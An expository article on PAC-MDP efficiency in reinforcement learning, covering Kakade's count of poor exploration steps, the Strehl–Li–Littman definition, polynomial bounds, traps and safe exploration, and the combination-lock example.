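# PAC-MDP efficiency: polynomial bounds on the samples, computation and memory of an exploration algorithm

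## Learning to act in an unknown environment

Researchers in reinforcement learning use PAC-MDP efficiency as a standard for judging algorithms that have to explore. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents, usually computer programs, that choose actions and try to collect as much numerical reward as they can. An agent that starts out ignorant of its environment must try actions to find out which are good, so some of its steps will be poor. An algorithm is efficient PAC-MDP if, with high probability, the number of poor steps, the computation per step and the memory all stay below polynomials in the size of the environment and the strictness of the demands on the agent. PAC-MDP stands for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". "Probably approximately correct" comes from a theory of learning from examples, and a Markov decision process is a model of the environment.

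### Markov decision processes

A finite Markov decision process, or MDP, has S states and A actions. At each step the agent observes its current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The reward and next state may be random, but the process is "Markov" because their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s is usually written T(s′|s,a).

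In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) assume that this cycle repeats forever from an arbitrary first state and that every reward is between 0 and 1. Rewards with known upper and lower limits can be rescaled to this range without changing the best way of acting.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state (for example, always going left in a particular square). Other policies depend on everything that has happened so far. A learning algorithm is a policy of this second kind, since its choice at step 5,000 depends on the 4,999 steps before it. It therefore has a score at every moment of its run, just as a stationary policy does.

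The score is the value. It uses a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which shrinks a reward t steps away by a factor of γ to the power t. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected discounted sum of future rewards:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the action after that, and E is the expectation over random outcomes. Each reward is at most 1, so any value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy attains from s.

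Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an agent on a map that can move one step north, south, east or west. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before that. A policy that reaches the goal in d steps has value γ^d, so with γ = 0.9 a route of five steps has a value of about 0.59 and a route of ten steps about 0.35. The best policy therefore follows the shortest path, even though the reward at the goal is the same however long the agent takes.

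They also prove that in any MDP of this kind, a single deterministic stationary policy attains V* from every state, even when V* is defined over policies that may use memory and randomness. The rest of the theory depends on this result. An agent that knew the transition probabilities and the rewards could compute such a policy before taking a step, and could follow it without remembering anything. The learner knows only S, A and γ, and has to find out the rest by acting.

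### How the agent gets its data

The difficulty of learning to act in an unknown environment depends a good deal on what access the agent has to it. PAC-MDP theory assumes the most restrictive kind of access, the online setting, in which the agent learns from what Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, calls "one unbroken chain of experience". The agent has no simulator and cannot restart, so if it enters a region with no exit, it stays there for the rest of the run. To learn what an action does in a distant state, it must first travel to that state, using whatever it has learned about how to get there.

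Learning is easier with reset access, which lets the agent stop and return to a starting state or, in Kakade's version, to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In 1994, Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proved that an agent with such a reset can learn near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time. According to Strehl and colleagues, this was the first proof of its kind. Much of the later work is episodic, meaning that the environment returns to a start state after a set number of steps.

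Learning is easier still with a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sample of what would follow. The learner can sample from a state without first having to reach it. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 state-action pairs, so 400,000 calls can give the learner 1,000 samples of each. An agent in an unbroken run may spend nearly all of 400,000 steps in the same few states, leaving it with few observations of the others.

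### Exploring and exploiting

An agent in the online setting must therefore choose at every step between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and exploring, which means taking another action in the hope of learning something that will increase its later rewards. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, note that an agent that explores too little may never reach optimal behaviour, while one that explores too much fails to earn good rewards in reasonable time.

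An agent can go wrong even in a very simple environment. Suppose there is one state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0.5. Action b gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.9. An agent tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher observed average. With probability 0.1, its only try of b gives 0. It then never tries b again, because the observed average stays at 0.5 for a and 0 for b. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent gets a value of 5 from then on, while always taking b would give an expected value of 9.

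Acting at random avoids that trap but makes no use of what the agent has learned. It can also be a poor way to explore. Agarwal and colleagues describe a chain of states in which only one of four actions leads a step onward and only the last state gives a reward. An agent that picks actions at random has a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of making ten correct choices in a row, and each further link divides that chance by four. The agent therefore has to explore deliberately, planning how to reach the states it knows least about while its model of the environment is still incomplete.

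The conflict between exploration and exploitation disappears in principle if the agent knows how probable each possible MDP is before it starts. As Kakade points out, it can then choose every action to maximise expected total reward, which already includes the value of information. Calling some of its actions "exploration" is then artificial. But the computation is infeasible except in special cases, such as certain problems with a single state, so most of the theory is about weaker goals than perfect exploration.

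### Why convergence was not enough

Before the late 1990s, what the theory mostly had to offer for general MDPs was convergence. The best-known result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps one number Q(s,a) for each state-action pair. The number estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it replaces the old estimate with a blend of old and new:

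Q(s,a) ← (1−α)·Q(s,a) + α·[r + γ·max_b Q(s′,b)]

The term max_b Q(s′,b) is the highest current estimate for any action b in the new state s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each state-action pair must also add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. Roughly, the infinite sum lets the estimates recover from a bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out.

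The convergence theorem for Q-learning does not bound how long learning takes. It would still apply to an agent that acted at random for its first 10³⁰ steps before starting to learn. Slow learning also occurs in less contrived cases. In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) compared two schedules for the learning rate. If the rate falls as 1/t, the time to converge can grow exponentially in 1/(1−γ), as they show with a simple example. If it falls as 1/t^ω, with ω strictly between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially. Both schedules meet the summation conditions, so the theorem guarantees convergence for both without distinguishing their speeds.

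The other gap is exploration. Kearns and Singh observe that the theorem requires trying every action in every state infinitely often but gives no strategy for doing so. Studies of convergence rates give more information about how long learning takes, but Strehl and colleagues note that these studies also rely on assumptions that simplify the exploration problem.

Watkins and Dayan conceded that requiring infinite trials might seem a strong condition, but argued that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one. Any finite set of observations may be misleading, so an agent that must be certain of behaving exactly optimally can never stop collecting them. A bound on learning time therefore requires accepting less than certainty and less than exact optimality.

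### Probably approximately correct

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) had already defined learning this way for classification, the problem of deciding whether an item falls under some concept. The learner sees examples drawn from an unknown probability distribution and outputs a rule. A class of concepts is learnable, in Valiant's sense, if some algorithm, for every concept in the class and every distribution, outputs with probability at least 1−1/h a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction 1/h of cases. The algorithm must also run in time polynomial in h, the size of the concept and the number of variables.

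Here the number h sets both the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure, and Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later authors write ε for the error and δ for the chance of failure. "Approximately correct" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

Valiant illustrates why both allowances are necessary with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds 100 types of marble in unknown proportions, and the learner wants to see every type. Some type may make up only a billionth of the urn, so no reasonable sample will reliably include it. The learner therefore has to settle for seeing types that together cover, say, 99% of the marbles. By bad luck, it may also draw the same common type repeatedly, so it has to settle for succeeding with, say, 99% probability.

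Once it accepts both, the number of draws it needs has a finite bound. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding a new type, and this can happen at most 100 times. By Valiant's formula, 2h(k + ln h) draws are enough for k types. With h = 100 and k = 100, that is about 21,000 draws, whatever the proportions of the types.

Valiant also followed the computer science convention of counting a computation as feasible if its number of steps is polynomial, and "efficient" in "efficient PAC-MDP" has the same meaning. Doubling the number of states S multiplies S² by four and S³ by eight, whereas adding a single state doubles 2^S. The convention is crude, because a bound of S⁵⁰ would count as feasible even though nobody could run the algorithm. But it does rule out methods whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of states,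 such as testing every policy in turn.

PAC learning has to be adapted for MDPs. Valiant's learner is not penalized for mistakes it makes before it outputs a rule, but an agent in an unbroken run has no separate training period. Kakade notes that there is no sharp boundary between training and testing, and that the agent's own actions help determine what data it gets. PAC-MDP theory therefore counts the agent's poor steps over the whole run.

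### A running example

A grid of ten squares by ten, with four moves that do not always succeed, gives an example to use in the formulas. It has S = 100 states and A = 4 actions, so there are 400 state-action pairs and 40,000 transition probabilities that the agent does not know. There are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, a number with 61 digits, which is too many to try them all.

Let γ = 0.9. The largest possible value is 1/(1−0.9) = 10, which an agent gets by receiving the full reward of 1 at every step forever. Let the accuracy be ε = 0.1, so a step counts as poor when the agent's value from its current state is more than 0.1 below V*. Where V* is 6, for example, a step is poor if the agent's value is below 5.9. This ε is 1% of the largest possible value, but 20% of V* in a state where V* is only 0.5. Let δ = 0.05, so the bound may fail on one run in twenty.

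Comparing these figures with the literature requires care because papers scale values differently. Kakade multiplies all values by 1−γ, so they lie between 0 and 1 for any discount factor. On that scale, the accuracy in the example would be 0.01.

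## Counting the steps on which a learner acts badly

Counting an agent's poor steps over a whole run requires a rule for which steps are poor. The usual rule comes from Kakade, who called the resulting count the sample complexity of exploration. Each step gives the agent one sample of how the environment behaves, so a count of steps is also a count of samples.

### Kakade's definition

Suppose the agent has reached step t. Its history is the partial path

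c_t = (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_t)

which lists every state, action and reward so far and ends in the current state. An algorithm A settles in advance how the agent will respond to anything that happens next, including what it will do with things it has yet to learn. Its value at step t is therefore well defined:

V^A(c_t) = E[r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … | c_t]

The bar means "given the history c_t". The optimal value depends only on the current state, s_t. Step t counts as poor if

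V^A(c_t) < V*(s_t) − ε

and the sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps t, over an endless run, for which this inequality holds. The number belongs to one particular run. A second run in the same environment may follow a different path and have a different count, which is why any bound on it has to come with a probability.

Kakade loosely calls the poor steps "exploration" and the others "exploitation". The labels depend on how well the agent does, not on what it is trying to do. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the agent drew a 0 on its only try of action b and has taken action a ever since. It has stopped trying to learn, but its value stays at 5 when 9 is possible, so all its remaining steps count as exploration and its sample complexity is infinite. An agent that tries an unfamiliar action with an expected loss below ε counts as exploiting.

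### Expected future, not reward received

The inequality compares expected rewards, so luck on a particular step makes no difference. An agent that always takes action b in that example receives nothing on about a tenth of its steps, but none of those steps is poor, because its policy has a value of 9 throughout and no policy has a higher value. Steps taken under a bad policy still count as poor, even if the agent happens to be rewarded several times in a row.

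The comparison also covers the algorithm's whole future, not just its next action. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, one that always gives reward 1 and one that always gives 0, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 as in the running example. An algorithm takes the rewarding action on every step except step 100. At step 100 its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, against an optimal value of 10. At step 99 its value is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and k steps before the mistake it is 10 − 0.9^k. This stays below 9.9 until k reaches 22, so steps 79 to 100 are all poor, and one wrong action results in a sample complexity of 22. With a discount factor closer to 1, the same mistake would count for more steps.

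The record of a run is not enough to compute the count, which depends on V*, which the agent does not know, and on the rewards the agent would have collected in futures that never happened. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, Strehl and Littman (2005) point out that the count ties evaluation closely to behaviour but is still based on expected values. They propose average loss, a measure that uses the rewards the agent actually received.

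Kakade gives a second version of the count for agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead without discounting. A counter runs from 0 to T−1 and then starts again. The agent's value at each step is its expected total reward until the counter next returns to 0, divided by T. As a result, if T = 100 and ε = 0.05, the last five steps of each block can never be poor, because losing the full reward on all five would lower the value by only 0.05.

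### What the count replaced

Fiechter's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (1994) stayed much closer to Valiant's PAC model. The learner practises from a fixed initial state, with resets, and must then produce a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, that policy's expected value from the initial state must be within ε of the optimal value. The learner's behaviour during practice does not matter.

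Strehl and Littman (2008) note in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that an agent with a reset can find a good policy after a number of steps that does not depend on the number of states. This is impossible in general without a reset.

Kearns and Singh avoided resets in their algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), but used different criteria for discounted and undiscounted rewards.

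In the discounted case, with probability at least 1−δ, E³ halts in some state after a polynomial number of actions and outputs a policy whose value from that state, with discounting restarted there, is within ε of optimal. Kearns and Singh explain that no learner could guarantee a near-optimal return from the state where the run began, because a learner that starts out ignorant will make early mistakes, and discounting makes it impossible to recover from these "youthful mistakes". With γ = 0.9, for example, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the weight of all rewards to come. An agent that earns nothing on those steps, when it could have earned 1 on each, loses about 9 out of a possible 10, however well it acts afterwards.

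Another candidate was the discounted return averaged over all the states the agent visits. According to Strehl and Littman, maximizing this is the same as maximizing average reward, so the discount factor is irrelevant.

In the undiscounted case the score is the average reward per step, so early mistakes matter less as the run gets longer. But some good policies take a long time to produce their rewards. Kearns and Singh give an example with two states and a single action. State 0 gives no reward, and on each step the agent has a small chance of moving permanently to state 1, which gives a high reward on every step. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent will wait about a thousand steps for its first reward, and no algorithm can shorten the wait. They therefore define the mixing time of a policy, for this purpose, as the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays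 within ε of its long-run average, whatever the starting state. For a given T, E³ is compared only with policies whose mixing time is at most T. With high probability, its actual average reward comes within ε of the best long-run average among those policies within a number of steps polynomial in T and the other quantities.

Kakade found the difference between these two guarantees "somewhat artificial". Mixing times seem unrelated to how E³ behaves, and the algorithm does not need to halt in the discounted case. If it keeps running, one can ask at every state it reaches whether it is acting near-optimally from there, and the same question applies with or without discounting. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an online timeline of the field, credits Kakade's thesis with removing the mixing-time assumption.

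For discounted rewards, the new guarantee is also stronger. E³ has a good policy for the one state where it halts, while an algorithm with a bounded count of bad steps acts near-optimally from every state it visits, except on a limited number of visits. It does not need to know what to do in other states. For example, an agent in the ten-by-ten grid might settle in a corner that gives as much reward as any other part. It may never learn its way around the remaining squares, but none of its steps in the corner will be poor.

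### A limited count without a deadline

A bound on the number of poor steps doesn't limit when they occur. No learner can guarantee that it will stop making mistakes by a fixed time because, as Strehl and Littman argue, it may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of an environment, and any learner will make mistakes when it gets there.

Suppose a wall divides the grid into two halves of 50 squares. On each step, whatever the agent does, it has a one in a billion chance of passing through to the other side and staying there. The agent learns the first half in perhaps a few thousand steps. It then acts well for about a billion steps, until it crosses over, finds 50 squares it has never seen, and starts acting badly again.

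During the long middle stretch, the agent does almost as well as one that knew the whole grid, even though it does not know the second half. The agent is so unlikely to cross soon that, with γ = 0.9, the second half adds less than a ten-millionth to the value of any state in the first half, far below ε = 0.1.

Some descriptions of PAC-MDP leave out this point. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) describes it as near-optimal behaviour at every step after an exploration time τ, where τ is at most polynomial in the relevant quantities. No algorithm can guarantee this for the divided grid, because τ would have to be longer than the wait at the wall, and the polynomial may not depend on the one-in-a-billion chance that makes the wait so long.

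The lack of a deadline also distinguishes the count from Valiant's framework, which has a separate training phase. Strehl and colleagues consider the count closer to the mistake-bound model, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. In that model, the learner makes a sequence of predictions, and the aim is to limit the total number of wrong ones.

Suppose one of 1,000 candidate rules is correct. The learner predicts whatever the majority of the surviving rules predict, and after each answer it discards the rules that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half of the survivors, so the learner can make at most nine mistakes. The ninth may come on the twentieth prediction or the ten-millionth, depending on when an example arrives that the majority gets wrong.

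PAC-MDP mistakes concern the quality of a policy, while Littlestone's concern the truth of a prediction. The agent also gets much less feedback. Littlestone's learner finds out after each prediction whether it was right, but an agent in an MDP sees only its immediate reward and never learns which of its steps were poor. Before Kakade, Fiechter's *Expected Mistake Bound Model for On-Line Reinforcement Learning* (1997) had already adapted the mistake bound to reinforcement learning, though it still used trials of fixed length from a fixed start state.

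Because the agent never has to output a final policy, it doesn't need to recognise when it has found a good one, as long as it follows one most of the time. Strehl and Littman consider this an advantage when only behaviour matters, because an agent that must recognise its own success may have to estimate the value of its current policy. E³ solves two models of the environment for this kind of reason, while a simpler algorithm solves one. If somebody needs to know when learning is over, for instance because the agent practises before it is deployed, Strehl and Littman recommend the criterion of Fiechter or of Kearns and Singh instead.

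### A trap that costs one step

The definition gives a strange result when a mistake is permanent. Suppose the agent's first action determines which of two regions it stays in forever. Going left leads to a region with a reward of 1 on every step and a value of 10. Going right leads to a region with no reward and a value of 0. The first action itself earns no reward, so the optimal value at the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

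An agent that goes right has a value of 0 where 9 was possible, so its first step is poor. From the second step on, it is in a region where V* is 0. Its own value there is also 0, which is optimal, so none of its later steps are poor. Its sample complexity is therefore only 1, even though it has lost all the value it could have obtained.

An agent that goes left can easily have a higher count. Suppose the good region has four actions, only one of which pays, and the agent tries the other three first and then keeps to the fourth. Its values on the first four steps are about 6.6, 7.3, 8.1 and 9, against optimal values of 9, 10, 10 and 10. All four steps are poor, so its count is four times that of the agent that gets nothing, even though it collects the full reward on every step after that.

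So the count is a bad way to rank these two agents, but if it also treated the later steps in the bad region as poor, no algorithm could have a finite bound that held for all MDPs. Swapping the two regions would not change what the agent sees before its first move, so any deterministic algorithm must go the wrong way in one of the two environments, and its count there would be infinite. Tossing a coin would not help, since the agent would still go wrong half the time, far more often than a δ of 0.05 allows. Strehl and Littman use a similar pair of disconnected regions to explain why Fiechter assumed resets, which avoid unfairly penalizing a learner for an arbitrary first choice. Judging each step from the agent's current state serves the same purpose without a reset.

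Counting the steps on which a learner acts badly also keeps the theory general. As a result, *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* notes, PAC-MDP avoids assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it can reset, or that it can sample transitions in parallel from an oracle.

Kearns and Singh had to make a similar concession when they extended their undiscounted result to environments where the long-run average depends on the starting state. They scored each competing policy by its average from the worst possible start. In the trap environment, every policy earns 0 from the bad region, so E³ is compared against a score of 0.

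### The safety objection

This explains why the agent should not be blamed for choosing wrongly, but the agent is still in the trap. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, observe that an agent can deliberately enter a "hell" state it can never leave and still qualify as optimal in the long run, because from then on it does as well as the best policy would. They add that PAC algorithms for finite MDPs have the same problem, and that it seems unavoidable wherever mistakes can be permanent.

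Traps pose a worse difficulty. *AIXIjs* (2017) cites a result by Jan Leike that, in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be optimal in the long run only if it explores enough to eventually fall into one. Something similar holds for Kakade's count.

Suppose an agent can receive a reward of 0.5 on every step by staying where it is, which has a value of 5. It can also pull a lever it has never tried. Pulling the lever gives no immediate reward, but every later step gives a reward of 1 in environment X and 0 in environment Y. An agent that never pulls the lever acts optimally in Y. In X, its value is 5 when 9 is possible, so every step is poor and its count is infinite. An agent that pulls the lever immediately has no poor steps in X and one in Y. An algorithm whose count is finite in X with probability 0.95 must therefore pull the lever with at least that probability. Because X and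 Y look identical until the lever is pulled, the algorithm will pull it in Y with the same probability and then receive no further reward. Kakade's standard therefore requires any agent with no other information about the lever to risk this loss.

How much this matters depends on how common traps are. Much of the theory of exploration concerns ergodic environments, which in this literature are those where some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, cannot recover on its own from a crash. They also say that the usual efficiency guarantees cease to hold in such environments. That is fair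 for results that assume ergodicity, but Kakade's does not. A bound on his count still holds for the helicopter, but the crash may add only a few poor steps to that count, so the bound offers little reassurance about safety.

Moldovan and Abbeel propose calling an exploration policy safe if, whenever the agent is recalled, some return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.99. Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm instead imposes a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Any policy that meets it also meets the original condition, but it may rule out some safe exploration.

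Recent experiments suggest that getting back is hard in practice too. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varies how reversible an agent's mistakes are. It tests a standard learning algorithm along with methods designed for safety or for learning without resets, including some that learn their own recovery manoeuvres. As mistakes became harder to reverse, agents using any of these methods increasingly got stuck in the trap, while agents with resets went on learning. When the layout of the hazards stayed the same but the inward pull was weak enough to escape, the methods that learn without resets no longer got stuck. These are practical methods without PAC-MDP guarantees, so the results do not test Kakade's definition. They do show that irreversibility itself caused the agents to fail, and that Fiechter's assumption of a reset was very convenient.

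*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that much of reinforcement learning "assumes away the problem" by considering only ergodic MDPs. Its negative results apply to any agent that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. The paper proposes an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration and its risks to a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

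*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) stays closest to Kakade. It keeps the count of poor steps but also requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action in an endless run. Making each step safe with high probability would not be enough, because an agent with a 0.1% risk on every step has less than a one in ten thousand chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The paper also compares the agent with the best policy that stays within a safe set of states and actions, since the best policy overall might run through dangerous ones.

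In this model, a negative reward marks a dangerous action, and the agent knows all the rewards beforehand. The problem is still not trivial, because danger can be delayed. A tightrope walker who loses balance may receive a reward of 0 at first and a negative one only on hitting the ground. An action is therefore safe only if the agent can then return to familiar states without taking a dangerous action. The agent learns which actions are safe by trying similar ones elsewhere, as a tightrope walker might practise on a rope a few feet up.

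The agent needs to be told which actions resemble each other and given an initial set of states and actions that are certain to be safe. Roderick and colleagues argue that some such knowledge is necessary, because without any, nobody could guarantee that even the first step is safe.

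## The definition of an efficient PAC-MDP algorithm

A count of poor steps is only a measurement. To turn it into a standard, somebody has to decide how large the count may be and in which environments the limit has to hold. In 2009, Strehl and colleagues called an algorithm "efficient PAC-MDP" if, for any ε above 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, its computation per step, its memory and its sample complexity of exploration are all less than some polynomial in

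S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ)

with probability at least 1−δ.

### Reading the clauses

The phrase "for any ε and δ" means that both numbers are inputs, which the user chooses before running the algorithm. The algorithm behaves differently for different choices, so strictly speaking it is a family of algorithms. An agent with ε set to 0.1 may settle permanently into behaviour that is 0.09 below optimal. A user who wants ε = 0.01 must set it at the start and accept more exploration.

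The polynomial uses the reciprocals 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ) because the task gets harder as ε and δ shrink and as γ approaches 1. For the PAC-MDP algorithm R-MAX, Strehl and colleagues prove a bound on the number of poor steps that grows as S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this bound by 1,000.

The polynomial may not depend on any other feature of the environment, not even the tiny chance of crossing the wall in the divided grid. Strehl and colleagues count this as an advantage over the bounds then available for regret, another measure of lost reward, because those bounds depend on quantities that may be hard to know in advance.

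Computation is measured per step because the run never ends and the total would be infinite. Memory is the storage the algorithm uses at one time. Both are bounded because an agent that takes a year to choose each action, or needs more storage every day, is of little use even if it makes few mistakes.

The bounds may fail on a share δ of runs, and on those runs the definition sets no limit, so the count may be infinite. As worded, the definition extends this allowance to computation and memory, though algorithms may not need it there. For example, *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and three co-authors, 2006) describes Delayed Q-learning, which keeps five tables with one entry per state-action pair. In the ten-by-ten grid, that makes 2,000 entries on every run.

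### One polynomial for every environment

The phrase "some polynomial" could mean that one polynomial has to serve all environments, or that each environment may have its own. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, leave no doubt. They fix the expression for the bound first. Only then do they let ε, δ, the discount factor, the MDP and its first state be anything at all. For the count of poor steps, there must be a polynomial p such that

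for all S, A, γ, ε and δ, and every MDP with S states, A actions and discount factor γ,

Pr[number of poor steps ≤ p(S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ))] ≥ 1−δ

If the order were reversed, so that the polynomial could be chosen after the environment, the condition would exclude almost nothing. An algorithm that makes 2^S mistakes in an environment with S states would make 2¹⁰⁰ mistakes in the grid, and that fixed number is a polynomial of degree zero. A larger grid would have a larger constant, so every environment would have its own polynomial even though the mistakes grow exponentially with S.

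Published definitions do not always state that a single polynomial must hold for all MDPs. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define the property for an algorithm "in an MDP" and then require that a polynomial exist. Read literally, this definition admits any algorithm with a finite count. They presumably mean one polynomial for all MDPs, since otherwise the word "polynomial" would be pointless.

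The same polynomial bound must hold for every MDP, so an algorithm is disqualified if no polynomial bound holds on even one family of MDPs, however well it does on others. Strehl and colleagues concede that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for the MDPs people encounter in practice.

### How the definition grew

Kearns and Singh had already put polynomial bounds on the number of actions and the total computation time of E³. Bounding the total made sense because their guarantees cover a finite part of the run. Kakade remarked in 2003 that reinforcement learning still had no formal definition of sample complexity, and he treated samples and computation in separate theorems. The computation theorem covers the whole run, however long, because the algorithm solves only a limited number of planning problems, saves the resulting policies, and from then on looks up its actions in a table.

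In 2006, Strehl and Li used "PAC-MDP" to mean only a polynomial bound on the number of poor steps, although they also listed memory and computation as essential traits of an algorithm. In *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, a 2006 conference paper that went online in 2012, Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) tried to reduce the computation per step. They added a polynomial bound on that computation and called the combination "efficient PAC-MDP". An algorithm was "simply PAC-MDP" if it met the definition without the computational requirement.

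In 2008, Strehl and Littman kept the same two conditions but allowed "PAC-MDP" as a short form of "efficient PAC-MDP", so an algorithm called PAC-MDP in that paper must also meet the bound on computation.

The 2009 paper added a bound on memory as a third condition and again distinguished "efficient PAC-MDP" from "PAC-MDP". It repeated word for word the 2006 sentence about dropping the computational requirement. In 2006 that left only the bound on poor steps, but the 2009 version, read literally, also keeps the bound on memory. Perhaps nobody revised the sentence when memory was added. Later papers, including Szita and Szepesvári's, use plain "PAC-MDP" for a bound on poor steps alone, which is the safer reading.

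Szita and Szepesvári's definition requires a bound polynomial in log(1/δ) instead of 1/δ, which is stricter. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2018) has the same requirement. Szita and Szepesvári also mention another way to count poor steps, based only on the agent's current action and assuming that it acts optimally afterwards. An agent with 22 poor steps under Kakade's rule because of a single wrong move at step 100 would have only one under this rule.

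Darwiche Domingues and colleagues count episodes instead of steps. An episode is poor if the policy's value, averaged over the possible start states, is more than ε below the best possible average. A policy can therefore do badly from a rare start state without its episodes counting as poor. If one episode in 1,000 begins in that state and the agent loses 10 units of reward in it, the average falls by only 0.01.

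In a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson uses "PAC" differently, to mean that the algorithm must output a near-optimal policy after a certain number of episodes, however badly it plays during them. This is closer to Fiechter's criterion than to Kakade's, so readers still have to check which quantity a "PAC" result in this field bounds.

### States listed one by one

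In the polynomial, S counts every state separately. A full table of transition probabilities has S²A entries, so a polynomial in S and A is also polynomial in the size of the table that describes the environment. It is normal in computer science to measure a problem by the size of its description.

But such a table is impractical for a large environment. If a control room has 30 on/off switches and the state is their combined positions, 30 binary variables can describe any state, but there are 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. With n switches, S is 2ⁿ and S² is 4ⁿ, so a bound that is polynomial in S is exponential in n. An efficient PAC-MDP algorithm could make S² mistakes in this control room, more than a billion billion, and still satisfy the definition.

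Valiant's standard was stricter in this respect, because it required running time polynomial in the number of variables, not in the number of their combinations. Kakade similarly notes that most guarantees for learning from labelled examples do not depend on the number of possible inputs, whereas many reinforcement learning algorithms depend polynomially on the number of states. Kakade considers this acceptable for small state spaces but adds that many realistic ones are prohibitively large or infinite.

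Even a better algorithm would have this problem, because for every algorithm there is an MDP in which it needs on the order of SA exploratory steps. Langford cites this lower bound, from Kakade's thesis, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* and finds it relatively unsurprising, since even writing down a policy takes a table of that size. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, Langford argues that the theory needs more assumptions or different ones, because the lower bound implies that nobody can solve the really big problems, yet people solve them every day.

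One possible assumption is that each switch's next position depends on only a few of the others. Strehl and colleagues list this among several kinds of structure that can reduce the number of samples exponentially. Even with this assumption, the agent still faces what *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* describes as a "fundamentally hard planning problem".

### The combination lock

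In the control room example, the difficulty comes from the number of states. Some algorithms make exponentially many mistakes even when there are few states, so they do not meet the definition. The standard example is the combination lock, a chain like the one Agarwal and colleagues describe, where one action leads onward and the only reward is at the far end. In the lock, all other actions lead back to the start.

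Suppose there are two actions and the agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row. If it acts at random, it takes 2,097,150 steps on average to reach the end. To see why, let E_k be the average number of steps it needs to get k links along the chain. It first has to get k−1 links along and then take one more step, which sends it back to the start half the time. On average it needs two such attempts, so

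E_k = 2(E_{k−1} + 1)

This gives 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, or 2^(k+1) − 2 in general, so each further link roughly doubles the wait. With four actions instead of two, the wait for 20 links is about 1.5 trillion steps.

An agent that records what it has tried needs at most 230 steps, provided it can assume that the lock is deterministic. In each new state it tries one action. If that sends it back to the start, it repeats the moves that worked to return to that state, then takes the other action. At worst, it chooses wrongly once in each of the 20 states, so it makes 20 wrong moves, 20 right ones and 190 moves to return to the states where it went wrong.

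An agent that is slow to open the lock adds to Kakade's count only in states where the optimal value is more than ε. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step once it reaches the end, and γ = 0.9. The optimal value at the start of the 20-link lock is then 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, well above ε = 0.1. With 50 links it would be only about 0.05, so an agent at the start would be within ε of optimal even if it never opened the lock.

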